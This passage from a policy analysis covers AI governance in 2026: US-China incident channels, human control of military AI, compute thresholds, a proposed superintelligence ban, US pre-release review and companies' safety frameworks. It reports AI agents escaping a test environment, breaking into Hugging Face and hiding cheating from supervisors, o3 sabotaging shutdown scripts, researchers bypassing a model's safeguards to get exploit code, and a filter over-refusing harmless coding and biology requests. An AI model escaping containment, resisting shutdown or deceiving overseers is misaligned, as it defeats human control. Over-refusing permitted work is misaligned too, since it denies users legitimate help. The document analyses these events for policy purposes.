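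That name could cause confusion, because an "SI incident" could mean a failure of any AI system or only of the most advanced ones. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that would far surpass people. On 29 September, days after announcing the channel, Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies 60 days to define the term, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the name change and "attaches importance" to it, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported.

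Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's research. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The arrangements set no red line, but they could help a government that has one, because it could ask the other government about a suspicious event before treating it as a violation.

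Such a question might have been urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese government network instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describe such dangers in proposals published shortly before the White House meeting. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang wants a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

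A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, when the United States was dealing with a Chinese balloon over its territory. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officers wait for the top leadership to agree on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An automated exchange of cyberattacks could end before the leadership agrees.

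Some vagueness about what counts as an incident could be useful, since officials could call without first settling whether an event met a definition. But Washington set out to define "super intelligence" only after it had announced the channel, which suggests that it had not planned the ambiguity. If the two governments named the officials responsible, agreed on a few examples and held a practice call, they would show that they understood the channel in the same way and had left only its outer limits undefined.

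### Chinese writing on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". It said that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet of such authority. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase as the looser "intelligence burst", so how alarming a foreign official finds the passage could depend on the translation.

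Other official Chinese writing that year took differing views of AI. In June the *Red Flag Manuscript* essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?") described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness and criticised people who treat it as a kind of digital life. In July Zhong's commentary on the *Qiushi* website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), called loss of control an increasingly accepted risk and blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety, citing the Hugging Face attack. In mid-September China rejected what it saw as American "fearmongering" about AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

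None of this amounts to a red line. The November warning did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It also concerns a danger to everyone, which in Tan's model of an AI race does little to stop either side from going first. Zhong's commentary even opposes stretching the idea of national security in AI or putting one country's security above another's. Its likely target is American export controls, but the same objection would apply to threatening a rival's projects, as in MAIM.

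Chinese developers do not behave as though their government had forbidden an intelligence recursion, MAIM's main red line. jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four limits on AI in a speech on 20 November, according to *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How should we set limits for AI agents?") (Xiao, 2026). One of them, a possible compromise, would let an AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution. A company could comply by having a manager sign off on each new version, so this limit would permit much of what MAIM is meant to deter.

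The variety of these statements suggests an unfinished debate more than a deliberately ambiguous threat. Speeches by senior leaders repeating the November language, or rules requiring Chinese companies to report progress towards automated research, would be much better evidence of a change in policy. To count as deterrence, the statements would also have to connect the danger to something Beijing might do about an American project.

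### "Joint guardrails" and human control

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. Bessent was a little more specific in a television interview on 20 November, though his description of the agreement varied. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

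These limits would prohibit different things. If a warship's defences detected an incoming missile and fired automatically because a sailor would be too slow, that would break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not a rule covering major actions. An AI system that chose hundreds of targets during a war might satisfy all three versions if an officer had approved the operation at the start.

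The evidence for the military part of the agreement is Bessent's account. jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

The two countries were clearer in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They specified which decision humans must control, but did not define human control. Sisson would build on that agreement by allowing only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang would add explicit red lines against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems by itself. Jiang also wants a shared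 definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two militaries can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

All of these lines restrict how a state uses its own AI and leave its rival free to develop more powerful systems. That makes them easier to accept but hard to check. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether an officer made a decision or just approved the computer's recommendation. In Altman's terms, the line would be unverifiable even if both sides defined it perfectly.

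Bessent's changing descriptions and the lack of any explanation from either side suggest that the two leaders agreed on a general principle and left the rest unsettled. Both militaries do, however, have a reason to keep the wording loose, since each may want automatic defences against fast attacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. A joint sentence published there, even a vague one, would be good evidence of real agreement. If Chinese officials still spoke only of human control in general, Bessent's "major military actions" would look more like an American interpretation.

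## Rules and discretion in regulating AI companies

The United States and China may never agree on what "human control" means, but each can set limits for companies on its own territory and punish those that break them. By the end of 2026, the European Union and California had written numerical thresholds into law. The US government was using criteria it had not published, and federal and state lawyers were applying much older laws against unfair business practices. AI companies have had to respond to all of these and have also written their own thresholds.

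### Thresholds in computing power

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute thresholds to decide which models need closer attention. A company may cross either threshold, but it then takes on extra duties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
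| Extra duties for large companies | None | With revenue above $500 million, publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

A company that crosses one of these thresholds faces testing and paperwork rather than sabotage, so legislators can accept a cruder threshold than a state threatening its rival could. The EU also lets officials correct mistakes. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, only the legislature can do that, although a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027.

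Both thresholds are becoming less useful. As companies spend more on training, the thresholds cover more models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10²⁵ operations, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Better algorithms also let capable models fall below the thresholds. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take less than 10²⁵ after about 27 months, and neither law's threshold would cover it. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

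Compute thresholds can also miss training done after the main run. Both laws count the compute a developer uses to refine its own model. But EU guidelines treat another company that modifies the model as responsible for the result only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute. A company could take a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, use another 5 × 10²⁴ to make it better at hacking, and stay well below that limit. Neither law counts the compute a model uses when it runs.

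The Institute for Law & AI cites compute thresholds as an example of misspecification, where a legal proxy doesn't match what legislators wanted to control. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose to avoid this problem by regulating large AI developers rather than particular models. California's revenue test partly takes this approach. A company's size is easy to check and doesn't depend on how it trains its models, but a size test would miss a small company that had copied or cheaply reproduced a dangerous model.

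### Banning listed traits

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity".

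The bill also lists "precursor" traits that would make a system illegal even if it were not superintelligent. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes one example from Sanders' office, the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Listing such traits is a way to ban a system before it is powerful enough to make the ban pointless.

The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and tests of existing models support this. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave several models maths problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. A court would have to decide whether a model that resists shutdown 7 per cent of the time "has" the trait, and whether it still does if the developer reduces the rate to 0.1 per cent. The main definition is no easier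 to apply, since current models already match skilled people at many tasks and the bill's summary doesn't specify how many tasks make a "broad range".

Supporters could answer that the law should prohibit systems that resist being switched off, and point to the recent Hugging Face attack, which Sanders cited when he announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents had tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. But if existing products have the forbidden traits, the bill amounts to compellence, because companies would have to withdraw them from sale. Legislators who want only to deter future systems would have to add numerical thresholds to the list of forbidden traits.

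### Judging conduct afterwards

Other laws set no threshold. Anyone who suffers harm can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care, but few juries have applied that standard to AI. A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let her negligence claim proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so other companies learned that they could be sued but not what precautions would have been enough.

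Liability also deters less well when a disaster would do more damage than the company could pay for. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so if it considers only what it could lose, it will give such a disaster a tenth of the weight it deserves.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for a victim to sue. It enforces Congress's 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a later definition, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that harm. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly asking about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to changes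 in how it designs its models.

California has a similar law. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the state's unfair-practices law. The non-profits want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

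The two suits show how broadly a word like "unfair" can be read. The state objects to how one company ran its tests, while the non-profits object to the whole industry's main activity. Until judges rule, a company can't tell whether better test environments would satisfy the law or whether nothing would.

### Washington's unpublished criteria

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to develop a classified way of testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory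 licence for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part. Within days, the government showed that it had other ways to make developers cooperate.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

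The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), eight other models, some of them much weaker, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had reasons it did not disclose. Still, the June order was about what a model could do, while the directive was apparently about whether users could get past its safeguards, so even a careful reading of the order would not have helped a company predict the directive.

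On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access at the government's request, although it rated the model below the "critical" level in its own safety framework. The public got access on 9 July, after further government testing. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

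Critics on the right and left think the official was describing a licensing system under another name. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of advance approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. No official had to state the threat, because the other companies had watched a competitor lose its best product overnight.

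The administration completed its voluntary framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), described it based on accounts from people familiar with the matter. The framework asked developers to submit closed American models for review if they had "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, a phrase that companies and officials could interpret differently. It exempted American models that anyone can download. In Altman's terms, the line was incomplete as well as imprecise, because a developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them.

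More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, listed basic points that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. The administration refused to produce them despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework itself.

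The government can reasonably keep its hacking tests secret, because if it published them, a developer could train a model to fail them and criminals would learn which weaknesses worried officials most. Those reasons don't apply to the rules about who must submit a model and how a company can contest a decision. Conner warns that an administration could secretly give early access to one political party and not the other, or approve one company's model while holding back its competitor's. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but the same danger of arbitrary enforcement led the Supreme Court to strike down Chicago's loitering law.

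### How companies reacted to the uncertainty

Secrecy leaves some parties more uncertain than others. Officials discussed the framework with leading companies' executives on 4 August, and the June order allows the government to share its test results with developers. OpenAI may therefore have had a fairly good idea of the threshold that autumn, while smaller companies, customers and foreign governments did not.

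Companies have a strong reason to take part even though the system is voluntary. Suppose a 30-day review costs a company $30 million in delayed sales, and a sudden withdrawal would cost it $120 million, including permanently lost customers. Volunteering is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a withdrawal by more than 25 percentage points. Executives can't calculate the real chance of a withdrawal, but Ramkumar reports that they consider skipping the review risky, particularly if someone raises a safety concern after the release.

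Anthropic's response fits the idea that people stay well away from a line they can't see. Its new filter was meant to block behaviour that the company itself regarded as ordinary defensive work, and as a result it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Some users complained of restrictions on coding and basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help its testers, and computing power for its research.

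However, Anthropic's filters were unusually cautious even before the directive. The company blocked many requests that were probably safe, so that a user who got slightly past the filters would still not reach anything dangerous. Some of the over-caution therefore came from the company's own fear of misuse. The directive's effect is clearest in the new filter, which targeted the one technique the government had complained about.

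OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. The company accepted a limited release two weeks after the action against Anthropic, which may have influenced its decision, but it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had expected that it might have to release the model in stages. The severity of the restrictions, which included government approval of each customer, surprised the company. It said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, so it was complying without agreeing that the model was too dangerous to release.

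Both companies kept building more powerful models and released stronger ones that autumn. On this evidence, uncertainty affected the timing of releases, who could use the models first and how strict the filters were, but there is no sign that it slowed research. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed in June that, without clear rules, companies could end up navigating "personalities and broader politics as much as policy". They may then spend time winning over officials, which doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

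Some in the industry would have preferred more explicit rules than the new system offered, like those under President Biden, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

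### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies began publishing their own thresholds in 2023, before either compute law took effect. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described increasingly dangerous levels of AI ability and promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied development and release to levels of risk. These promises resemble red lines, but each company sets its own, checks its own compliance and judges any breach.

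The wording of the thresholds ranged from loose to quite exact. One of Anthropic's 2024 thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined a critical level of self-improvement partly by speed. A model would reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. This is a measurable version of an intelligence recursion, but a company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold only after months of very rapid progress. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, which is much harder to measure.

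When a model came close to a threshold, the companies often couldn't tell whether it had crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic training to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. In these cases doubt led to more caution because each company had decided to treat a model that might have crossed the threshold as if it had.

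Anthropic found the research threshold even harder to assess. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so highly on the company's automated tests that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. The company relied partly on its own staff's judgement of whether the model could replace a junior colleague. Staff who use a model every day are well placed to judge it, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

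Both companies also revised their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category, saying it would manage the problem through other policies. It also said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any relaxation, to confirm that the danger had really changed, and to remain more protective than the competitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, noting that the new framework had dropped a promise to test specially trained versions of its models.

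OpenAI's reasoning is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less if another sells a model with the same dangerous ability. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to loosen their safeguards in steps that each looked small.

In May 2025, about a week before it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with broad access who might steal the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the company had weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them. Anthropic presented the change as clarifying which threats the standard covered. Whatever the motive, the timing makes the original promise look less reliable, because a threshold restrains a company only if it still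 applies when the company reaches it.

A larger revision followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy committed it to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review. The company said that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

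Chris Painter of METR read the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Salami tactics pose the same problem, but here there is no opponent, since a company can take each small step in good faith. Anthropic's reply also has some force, because a threshold that nobody can measure would not set off an alarm either, and regular reports may at least show outsiders how the company is reasoning.

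SB 53 now gives these promises some legal weight. A large developer has to follow its published framework or risk a fine, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still weaken a threshold, though it is harder to do so quietly. The law may also discourage exact promises. If a company pledges to stop at a specific test score, continuing past that score is a clear violation that the state can punish, whereas a company that pledges to act when risks become "significant" can usually argue that they have not.
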